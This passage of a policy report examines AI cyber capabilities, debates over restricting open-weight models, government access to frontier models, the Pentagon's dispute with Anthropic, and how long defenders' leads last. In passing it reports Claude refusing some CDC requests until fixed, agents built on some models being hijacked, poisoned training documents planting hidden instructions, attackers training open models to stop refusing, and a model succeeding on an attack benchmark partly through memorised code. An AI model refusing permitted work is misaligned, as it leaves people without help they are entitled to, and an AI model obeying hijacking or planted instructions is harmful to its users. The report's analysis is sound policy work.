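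Some advocates think such a restriction would be unconstitutional too. The Abundance Institute argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to the Commerce Department that the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people publishing open models. The nearest precedent dates from the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein, publish an encryption algorithm. According to Lawfare, a district court held that his source code was speech and that requiring him to get permission was a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. The government loosened its encryption rules before the appeals court issued a final ruling.

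Source code is easier to defend as speech than a model's parameters. Programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody can learn what a developer meant by reading a trillion numbers. A model's answers look more like speech than its parameters do. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that the Constitution protects many AI outputs, but the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to decide, and the parties settled. Even if courts protect essays written by chatbots, they might not protect working exploits. So far, developers have won some protection from retaliation, but almost none from a general rule on who may use a model.

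### What local control offers defenders

Neither officials nor its developer can decide who uses an open-weight model. A defender that runs one on its own computers does not have to apply for access, and nobody can refuse a request in the middle of an attack or switch the model off afterwards. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, software developers who had relied on it turned to GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that later helped Hugging Face.

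An organisation that runs a model itself can also keep its confidential data in-house. In January a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with users' identities removed, to news organisations that were suing it. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* uses the case to show that outsiders can obtain a provider's records. For a bank, such records might include a list of unrepaired flaws. If the bank runs a model itself, no provider holds those records, and the bank can train the model further on its own code.

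Price matters most to small defenders. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a House of Representatives report which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a word or part of one) as Chinese models. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

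But hardware limits local control. New laptops can run a model of about 120 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. An organisation that wants the strongest open model will probably have to rent servers and again trust a cloud company with its data, though it can choose which one.

Chinese models also bring security problems. The Manhattan Institute cites a CAISI test in which outsiders could hijack software agents built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, 12 times as often as agents built on American models. An open-weight model from OpenAI resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so open weights were not the cause. Researchers have also shown that a few hundred poisoned training documents can plant a hidden instruction in a model. Nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese state has done this, but defenders who give a model access to their network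 cannot reliably rule it out.

### The comparison with open-source software

In July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking the US government not to restrict open models too early. Within two weeks, more than 270 had signed it. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that open models, like open-source software, become safer because many people can examine them.

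Open-source software becomes safer when someone reads the code, finds a mistake and publishes a fix, which every honest user wants to install. This can be slow, as FreeBSD's 17-year-old flaw shows, but once someone found that flaw, publishing the code had helped defenders more than attackers.

Public scrutiny can't fix a model's parameters the way it can fix a program's code. Outsiders can probe an open model for weaknesses and write better safeguards, which helps people who want a safe model. But the danger comes from something the model does well, and an attacker who wants that capability can keep the old version and train it to stop refusing. Publishing the model gives an attacker the full capability on the first day, whereas publishing a program's code gives only the chance to look for a mistake in it.

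The comparison works better for other software that people check with an open model than for the model itself, because flaws found in that software do get repaired for everyone. Whether this outweighs the help open models give attackers depends on how quickly the repairs reach the machines that need them.

A developer also cannot recall a released model. Each download is a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer, so deleting the original or adding safeguards to the next version does not change the earlier copies. The letter's signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

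MacCarthy (2026) replies in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a ban could still partly work. Most people download models from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches all of these. Ordinary companies would stop using a banned model, and criminals would have to look harder for it. He admits that the law would not easily reach hosts abroad and hopes for cooperation with China. Such a ban would take the model away from law-abiding defenders first, so it makes sense only for a model whose defensive value is small compared with the harm it can do.

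### Releasing open models on a schedule

The case for testing a model before release is stronger when its weights will be open, because the release cannot be undone. Yet the US testing framework of August covers only closed models. Tech Brew suggested this is probably because a safety review achieves little if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. That is a good reason not to rely on safeguards, but examiners could still measure what the model can do without them.

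Several participants in this debate agree more than their rhetoric implies. Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and asked for mandatory testing of capable models, open or closed (AI Central's *Cui Bono*). AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for openness by default but allows for mandatory outside evaluation before release. Its argument rested partly on the claim that the best models gave attackers only a negligible advantage, which was more plausible in August 2025 than after Mythos Preview.

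The Manhattan Institute's plan, written by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, would trade antitrust protection for open releases to create a dependable supply of open models. They observe that American developers release open models voluntarily and at irregular intervals, so a company that builds on one cannot tell when a better version is coming. A fixed schedule of independently evaluated releases would let such a company plan ahead, and competition among hosts would push the price down towards the cost of computing.

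The released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to existing firms' intellectual property. The proposal acknowledges that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. It is probably narrowest in cybersecurity, where an examiner who took the risk seriously would hold back the models that defenders most want. The Hindustan Times piece proposes removing dangerous capabilities before release, but Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws came from general progress in coding and reasoning, and removing it could also damage the model's ability to repair software. Scheduled releases would be more useful for work that does not need the strongest model, such as reconstructing an attack from logs.

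The plan also lets developers decline the bargain. To get every capable open model evaluated, Congress would have to require it, and someone would need the power to block the release of a model that failed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position of this kind, in which developers share more capable models under suitable conditions and withhold them when there is a credible threat of misuse.

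### Liability and prosecution instead of access controls

Governments could punish people who misuse models instead of restricting the models themselves. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that prosecutors should pursue "conduct, not code", and notes that the US government considered banning strong encryption in the 1990s but never did so outright. Encryption and frontier models each have millions of legitimate users.

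Prosecution deters people whom the police can identify and arrest, but many of the gangs that extort money from hospitals operate from countries that will not extradite them. Wide access may also make them harder to identify. A developer that sells access through accounts can give investigators records of who asked for an exploit and when, but a criminal who runs an open model on his own server leaves the developer no such records.

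Developers are easier to sue than anonymous criminals, but a court would have to decide what precautions a developer owed to strangers. A closed developer can point to its identity checks and monitoring, while an open-weight developer cannot supervise its users. If damages were high, no American company would risk publishing a capable open model. Low damages would change little, and a Chinese developer with no property in the United States could ignore a judgment of any size.

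Liability looks more promising for those who sell insecure software or leave known flaws unrepaired. Courts can find them, and liability gives them a reason to fix flaws whichever model an attacker uses. But it takes time to work, because companies have to rewrite old code and replace unsupported machines. A rural hospital might not be able to pay for either, and damages awarded years later would not help it keep its emergency department open during an attack.

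## Do governments have better models than private users?

Early access to models is meant to help officials before an attack, but it gives the state a lead only if officials get something others lack. Public evidence suggests that American national security agencies have had models with fewer safeguards than the public gets, and have sometimes had them earlier. These agencies have rarely had a model that was unavailable to a developer's other trusted partners, and there is no sign that they are ahead of the developers' own staff. Many other officials have had worse tools than ordinary paying customers.

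A government can be ahead in several ways, and one advantage does not bring the others with it:

- A stronger model: the state has a model more capable than anything others can use. It would have to train this model itself or persuade a developer to supply nobody else.
- Earlier access: officials get the same model some weeks before other users, as Executive Order 14409 provides.
- Fewer safeguards: the model is the same, but it refuses less.
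- More computing power: officials can run more copies of the model for longer. In April, Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently at that rate, someone who can pay for ten has a 97% chance that at least one works.
- Secret data: an agency can give an ordinary model intercepted messages, samples of foreign malware or a list of unpublished flaws.

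The best-documented government advantage is looser safeguards. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of its model for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only recorded a risk score for each request, which Anthropic could not see. The Pentagon's usage policy also allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

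Other parts of the government did not automatically get the same treatment. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude and faced the same obstacle as a private laboratory. Claude refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

### NSPM-11 and the gap it was meant to close

Three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay, ensuring technological overmatch", meaning clear superiority over adversaries. A later section orders the agencies to speed up purchasing and close "the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what their workforce can use, which suggests that the public had better models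 than agency staff did.

The two aims are compatible, because American agencies could trail American consumers and still be ahead of China's. But the memorandum is strong evidence against the idea that the state had been secretly using better models, because an administration that wanted to look strong had little reason to invent the gap. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) likewise described a growing view in the White House that the agencies were adopting frontier models too slowly.

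Security rules explain part of the delay. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret projects, long enough for developers to replace their best models more than once. Officials may also have a good model without the software that makes it useful. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous official who said in September that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription produced as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI use, did not let other programs call its models, so the official could not build agents or connect a model to an email inbox. One person's estimate is weak evidence about the tools NSA specialists use, but it shows that buying a strong model does not close the gap by itself.

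The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence branches 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing procedures. An agency could meet this deadline without obtaining a new model.

Some of the intended changes happened. ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's model, became available on GenAI.mil around the end of August. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that the department had been wrong to rely on a single model and now wanted several. But the move to several models had begun before the memorandum. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use products from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in classified systems. On 13 November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, but The Vanguard USA (2026)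 reported that its programmes continued unchanged. The agencies do not appear to have announced the revised procedures, but some of the work may be secret, since the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

#### The rule against switching models off

NSPM-11 also tells agencies to make sure no company can disable, degrade or block a model their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. In practice this means running a copy on computers the developer cannot reach.

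Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to its Claude Gov model once it was deployed in a national security system. The company could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy.

A rule against altering a model in secret also covers improvements, so every update needs official approval. If the approvals are slow, the agency will keep a dependable model that falls further behind the frontier. The rule also does not require a developer to supply its next model. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer of the NSA, describes the United States as a customer of technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

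The government can also interrupt its own access to models, and a rule aimed at vendors does not prevent that. In June, the month of the memorandum, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The largest known loss of government access began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon demanded a contract clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The demand came during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

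Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it.

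Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The court's account of the negotiations mentions only the two bans, so Michael was either describing older terms or exaggerating.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, four days after announcing the designation. The label lets the government exclude a supplier whose products could expose it to sabotage or spying. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company. Yet it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Freedom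 Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that the military used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. An immediate ban would have deprived the armed forces of a model they were using in a war.

#### The lawsuits and who still has access

Judge Lin's ruling did not restore Anthropic's place at the Pentagon, because the designation that the appeals court in Washington upheld rests on a separate 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. The majority accepted that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment. The judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. On that reasoning, almost any developer could count as a risk if it disagreed with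 the Pentagon about what its model should do.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. A week later, 17 former national security officials backed the request, warning that the ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The Pentagon's ban stands unless the full court takes the case and rules for Anthropic.

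Access now differs from one part of the government to another:

- Civilian agencies: the General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing, removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its list of approved suppliers after Trump's February order. It restored the company once Judge Lin had temporarily blocked the order on 26 March. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the government as a whole.
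- The Pentagon: Michael said in September that about 90% of its classified work had moved to other models. In October a spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Asked in November whether it was using Claude at all, Michael answered more narrowly that it was not doing so for "war activities" or supply chain work.
- The NSA: although the agency belongs to the Defense Department, it had access to Mythos while the designation was in force. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. It is unclear whether any part of the NSA still had the model after October.

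Waivers under NSPM-11 are one way to reconcile such access with a ban. Agencies are supposed to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but they may grant waivers of up to a year for urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence. Michael had said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the administration was handling across the whole government. Officials evidently wanted the model's cyber capabilities even though they called its maker a risk.

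The Pentagon partly chose this loss, and other developers' models have reduced it. Michael said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but an OpenAI model also performed about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's April tests. Even so, the department can no longer switch to Anthropic when that company has the best model, whereas a private firm with no military business can. Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, asks how the country benefits from cutting itself off from the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

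### How Britain lost and regained access

Other governments depend on Washington as well as on the developers for access to new models. AISI is the best-funded public body that regularly tests models before release, and it does so under voluntary agreements with the developers. In September, Bloomberg reported (via NDTV Profit) that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure.

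It is unclear how much access Britain lost. The Indian Express reported that British ministers never confirmed a general loss. But in a letter published that month, AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Britain therefore lacked at least one of the strongest models, although its testers had helped examine earlier ones.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced in October that AISI was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

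Few states would have regained access as easily. Britain is a close intelligence ally, and its testers do work that American developers find useful, but it still needed a political favour. A country with neither advantage might wait much longer, and would meanwhile have to use an open-weight model some months behind the frontier.

The October deal also restored access for testing but did not promise British ministries the right to use the models on their own networks. Such use would need a separate agreement with a developer, and Washington could interrupt that agreement in the same way.

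### Who has the restricted models

Developers do not publish full lists of who uses their restricted models, but official statements and news reports identify some of the groups.

| Model | Known users |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners in April; Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries around the start of June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and parts of the NSA |
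| Claude Mythos 5.1 | In September, only organisations in the United States |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled | AISI, for testing |
| Unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models | The developers' own researchers; any official testers are not public |

Officials who can use these models are clearly ahead of the public. Ordinary customers of the same developers get stricter safeguards, and Anthropic's pause in general releases may leave them further behind. But officials may not have the same lead over serious attackers, who could be using stolen access or an open-weight model.

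The state's lead over trusted partners is much smaller. Officials can get a head start during the review period, but partners catch up once they receive the model. The state's influence over who becomes a partner is a more lasting advantage. In September that influence seems to have favoured American organisations over allied governments, so a private company in Texas might have had a better model than the British government.

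A developer's employees can use a model before anyone else, while it is still in training. They can also change it, which customers cannot do, and they know from experience which instructions and tools work best. The Anthropic engineers inside the NSA may have been there to pass on some of that knowledge. A government could match the employees' access by placing its own staff inside a company, but that would not put it ahead of the developer.

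### State and private computing power

To get ahead of the developers, a state would probably have to train its own model, and it would start with much less computing power. El Capitan, which the US Department of Energy uses mainly for nuclear weapons research, became the world's top-ranked supercomputer in late 2024. It cost about $600 million and has some 44,500 accelerator chips, the kind that do most of the computing in AI. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public computer for AI, has 5,448. xAI reported having about 200,000 such chips at a single site in 2025. These comparisons are rough because the chips differ in speed and El Capitan was built for physics calculations that need much greater precision than AI does.

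Private companies are also spending far more on new capacity. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres. In the 2024 fiscal year, Congress gave US intelligence programmes about $106 billion in total, which also had to pay for satellites, salaries and all their other expenses.

The United States could afford a large AI project if Congress funded it, as advocates of a state project want. NSPM-11 is much more limited. It calls for a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power, including new high-security facilities, subject to available funds. The plan was due in early September.

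Secret budgets make it less certain how government models compare with private ones, but a secret project to train a frontier model would be very hard to hide. Very few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, and a large training cluster uses as much electricity as a city. The project would also need hundreds of skilled researchers, who would have to stop publishing and stop changing jobs publicly.

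Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. An agency could therefore buy access to a commercial model and use its own machines to search a particular target more thoroughly than most private users could afford to. Cloud companies own far more chips and could do the same, so the agency's advantage would mainly be over smaller organisations.

The government also has little influence as a buyer. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic and three other developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's annual revenue rate passed $47 billion the following May, so the full value of its two-year contract would have been less than half of one percent of a year's revenue at that rate. Nguyen counts the United States among the largest customers for frontier AI, and contractors' purchases would add to the total. But the direct contracts were too small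 to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms, and the government's threats relied on its legal powers instead.

### What happened to secret leads in cryptography

States have been well ahead of private researchers before, most clearly in cryptography, where intelligence agencies discovered two important methods years before outsiders published them.

In older encryption systems, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. Delivering keys to every military unit was slow and risky. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that the sender and recipient might not need to share a key. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. It relied on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but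 working out the primes from the result is very hard. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, soon found a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997, but its lead did not last long. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a method much like Cocks's in 1977, about four years after his. GCHQ made little use of its lead because the calculations were slow on the computers of the time. Academics and companies turned the published versions into the protection that online banking and shopping later relied on.

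The NSA's lead in differential cryptanalysis lasted much longer. Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking a cipher, a procedure that scrambles a message using a key. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the scrambled versions. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir described the method publicly around 1990 and found that the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher the US government had adopted in 1977, resisted it surprisingly well.

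Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the cipher at IBM, explained why in 1994. IBM's team had known about the attack since 1974 and had chosen the cipher's internal tables to withstand it. The NSA already knew about the method too, and IBM agreed to keep it quiet because the United States would have lost its advantage over other countries if it were published. The NSA and IBM kept the secret for some 16 years, while the cipher protected its users against an attack they didn't know about.

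These leads arose when few people outside government worked on cryptography. The agencies employed many of the best specialists, and private demand for encryption was small. A few mathematicians with modest equipment could make a major discovery and keep it inside one building. Intercepted messages also gave the agencies practical problems that universities did not have. The advantage shrank once computer networks created commercial demand and academics began to publish. Secrecy could not stop others from making the same discoveries independently.

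Most of these conditions are missing for frontier AI. Private developers employ most of the leading specialists, own most of the equipment, and learn a great deal from how their customers use the models. A small government team might still invent a new training method, but testing it at full scale would require a large cluster or a developer's help.

Secret data is the main exception. The NSA has material that no developer can buy, including intercepted traffic and knowledge of foreign networks. With it, a commercial model could do better on a particular intelligence task than the same model in private hands. This lead could last as long as the data stayed secret and useful, but it would hardly help a hospital that could not see the data.

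Outsiders would also find a government lead hard to detect. Nobody could tell from the published Data Encryption Standard in 1977 how much its designers knew, so the absence of a visible government lead today is weak evidence that none exists. The scale of private investment is better evidence against a secret general-purpose model, but it does not rule out narrower advantages. OpenAI and Anthropic researchers recently used unreleased models to find flaws in cryptography, the NSA's speciality, and the public does not know whether the agency had already found them.

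## How long can a lead last?

How long defenders keep a lead in frontier AI depends on who is attacking them and how that attacker gets an equal model. The lead has recently lasted about four to seven months against attackers who wait for an open-weight model, but it may last only weeks against a state that steals the developer's own model. A lead of 16 years, like the NSA's in cryptanalysis, looks out of reach.

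### How attackers catch up

The slowest and most expensive way to catch up is to develop a comparable model independently, which only a large company or a rich state can do. Z.ai, the Chinese developer whose GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face, had its next model, GLM-5.3, practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A government with such a developer in its territory could ask for the model before anyone else gets it. China's intelligence services had that opportunity with GLM-5.3, though there is no public evidence that they used it.

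Most criminals can only wait for someone to publish a model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, limited it to selected security partners for two weeks, and then released it under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify it almost as they like. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back the criminal economy, so a privately run model that helps with many tasks could change it a great deal. A gang still needs hardware to run a model this size, but it can rent servers. A gang that wants to use an ordinary graphics card may have to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for such cards match frontier performance within a year.

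Distillation mainly serves rival developers, who have the staff and computers for it. If they publish the result, criminals get it too. A rival can start copying only once it has access to the original model, usually at public release. Distillation also transfers only what the original model will answer. That may explain a result from July, when AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, the model the White House accused Moonshot of training on Fable 5's answers. On ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, whose headline gives distillation as a possible reason. If Moonshot did copy Fable 5, that model's safeguards would have kept most answers about exploits out of Kimi K3's training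 data.

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to wait for a release or train anything. A hostile state is well placed to do this because it has spies to steal the weights and computers to run the model. It also has good reason to keep the theft secret, because publishing the weights would give the model to its own enemies. Defenders might therefore lose their lead and not know it for months.

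Stolen accounts suit smaller groups, since criminals already trade in stolen passwords. Someone who takes over a trusted partner's account gets that partner's permissions, possibly on the same day the partner does. But the developer keeps the model, can see the requests and can close the account. Failed safeguards help the widest range of attackers, including people with little money or skill, but this access is also temporary. A state might prefer either route to stealing the model for a short operation, but it could hardly build a long campaign on access that the developer can withdraw.

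### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind in general capability by an average of four months, compared with three in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the open-weight model that scored highest on an index combining many benchmarks, then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

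The length of the lag depends heavily on how Epoch defined "not significantly better". Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of those recalculations. This rule is generous, and when Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 had caught up with GPT-5 but not with Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 151.6 in April, compared with 150 for GPT-5 the previous August and 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old.

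Epoch gives two reasons to think the true gap is larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach open models through third-party hosts that may not run the models well.

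Open-weight models may not lag by the same amount in hacking as they do in general, so AISI tested hacking separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. It gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

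AISI's internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lead had shrunk. But the July figure is weak evidence about the newest skills. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had improved sharply in April, and AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat that improvement.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's index of cyber skills. AISI's earlier estimate was four to seven months. The change may mean that the April models had moved out of reach again, but it could also be due to Epoch and AISI using different tests. The size of the gap also depends on which skills are measured. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable to a model from December 2025 overall, but to one from February 2026 on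 cyber.

All these figures give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, which may differ from the time open models will need to match today's best closed model. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months on one popular index, with a score of 51. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 by then, and nobody could know how long open models would take to close that nine-point gap.

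### Benchmark scores and usable attacks

A model can be less dangerous than its test score suggests. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Such code is still useful to a criminal whose target has the same flaw, but much less useful against software the model has never seen, such as a bank's own.

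Careful tests of the same model can disagree. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. From results like these, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that attackers now had a model comparable to Mythos Preview, writing that such models "have now arrived". Epoch's broader index implies that GLM-5.3 was still behind. Both can be right, since a model may catch up at exploiting browsers before it does at attacking whole networks. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and gains if people see open models as dangerous.

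A weaker model's lower price can partly make up for its lack of skill. Vals, another testing company, had models break into two simulated corporate environments. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81% of the objectives and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make several attempts with the weaker model for each one with the stronger. The OpenAI model's advantage was clearer in the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's. It met 27 of the 31 objectives there, and DeepSeek met 21.

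Attackers also need more than capability. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026), a security writer observed that opportunistic criminals still do well from flaws that are years old, and that he had seen no rise in attacks using unknown ones. Such criminals may ignore a new capability for months after it becomes available to them, but they can adopt it quickly once it is profitable. A critic of open release told The Next Web, in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, that hospitals cannot match a ransomware crew's ability to change tactics in a week.

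The lag in usable attacks can be longer than the benchmark lag if criminals are slow to change their habits, or shorter if an older model is already good enough for the job. Lee (2026) gives an example of a shorter lag in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. GLM-5.3 did not need to match the frontier to turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

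### Cheaper training helps leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why capabilities spread even while the leading developers stay ahead. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time because chips get cheaper and training methods need less computing. This has an "access effect", in which more people can afford a model of a given ability, and a "performance effect", in which everyone gets a better model for the same money, including the developers with the most to spend.

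Suppose, purely for illustration, that efficiency triples every year and that a frontier model costs $900 million to train. A model of equal ability will cost $300 million next year and $100 million the year after, when a follower with a $100 million budget can build one. By then the leader's $900 million buys what would have cost $8.1 billion at the start. The follower is still two years behind. In general,

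lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain).

The follower can shorten the lag by increasing its spending relative to the leader's. Faster efficiency gains also shorten the lag, even if neither budget changes, because they make up for the same budget ratio in less time.

This simple version is incomplete because it assumes that both sides learn about better methods at the same moment and get equal value from their computers. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 86 times less computing to train than Grok 4, released in July 2025, yet Kimi scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. With a threefold yearly gain, the formula predicts a lag of about four years, but the actual lag was under seven months. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its computers inefficiently. Even so, followers seem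 to catch up faster than their computing budgets would allow, whether through distillation, published research or their own inventions.

The performance effect is the part of the argument that favors defenders. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect those who invest most in computing to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives society some warning if those investors report what they find. The advantage is smaller where performance on a task has a ceiling. If an older model can already take over a badly maintained server every time, a better model can't improve on that.

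### When a constant lag is not enough

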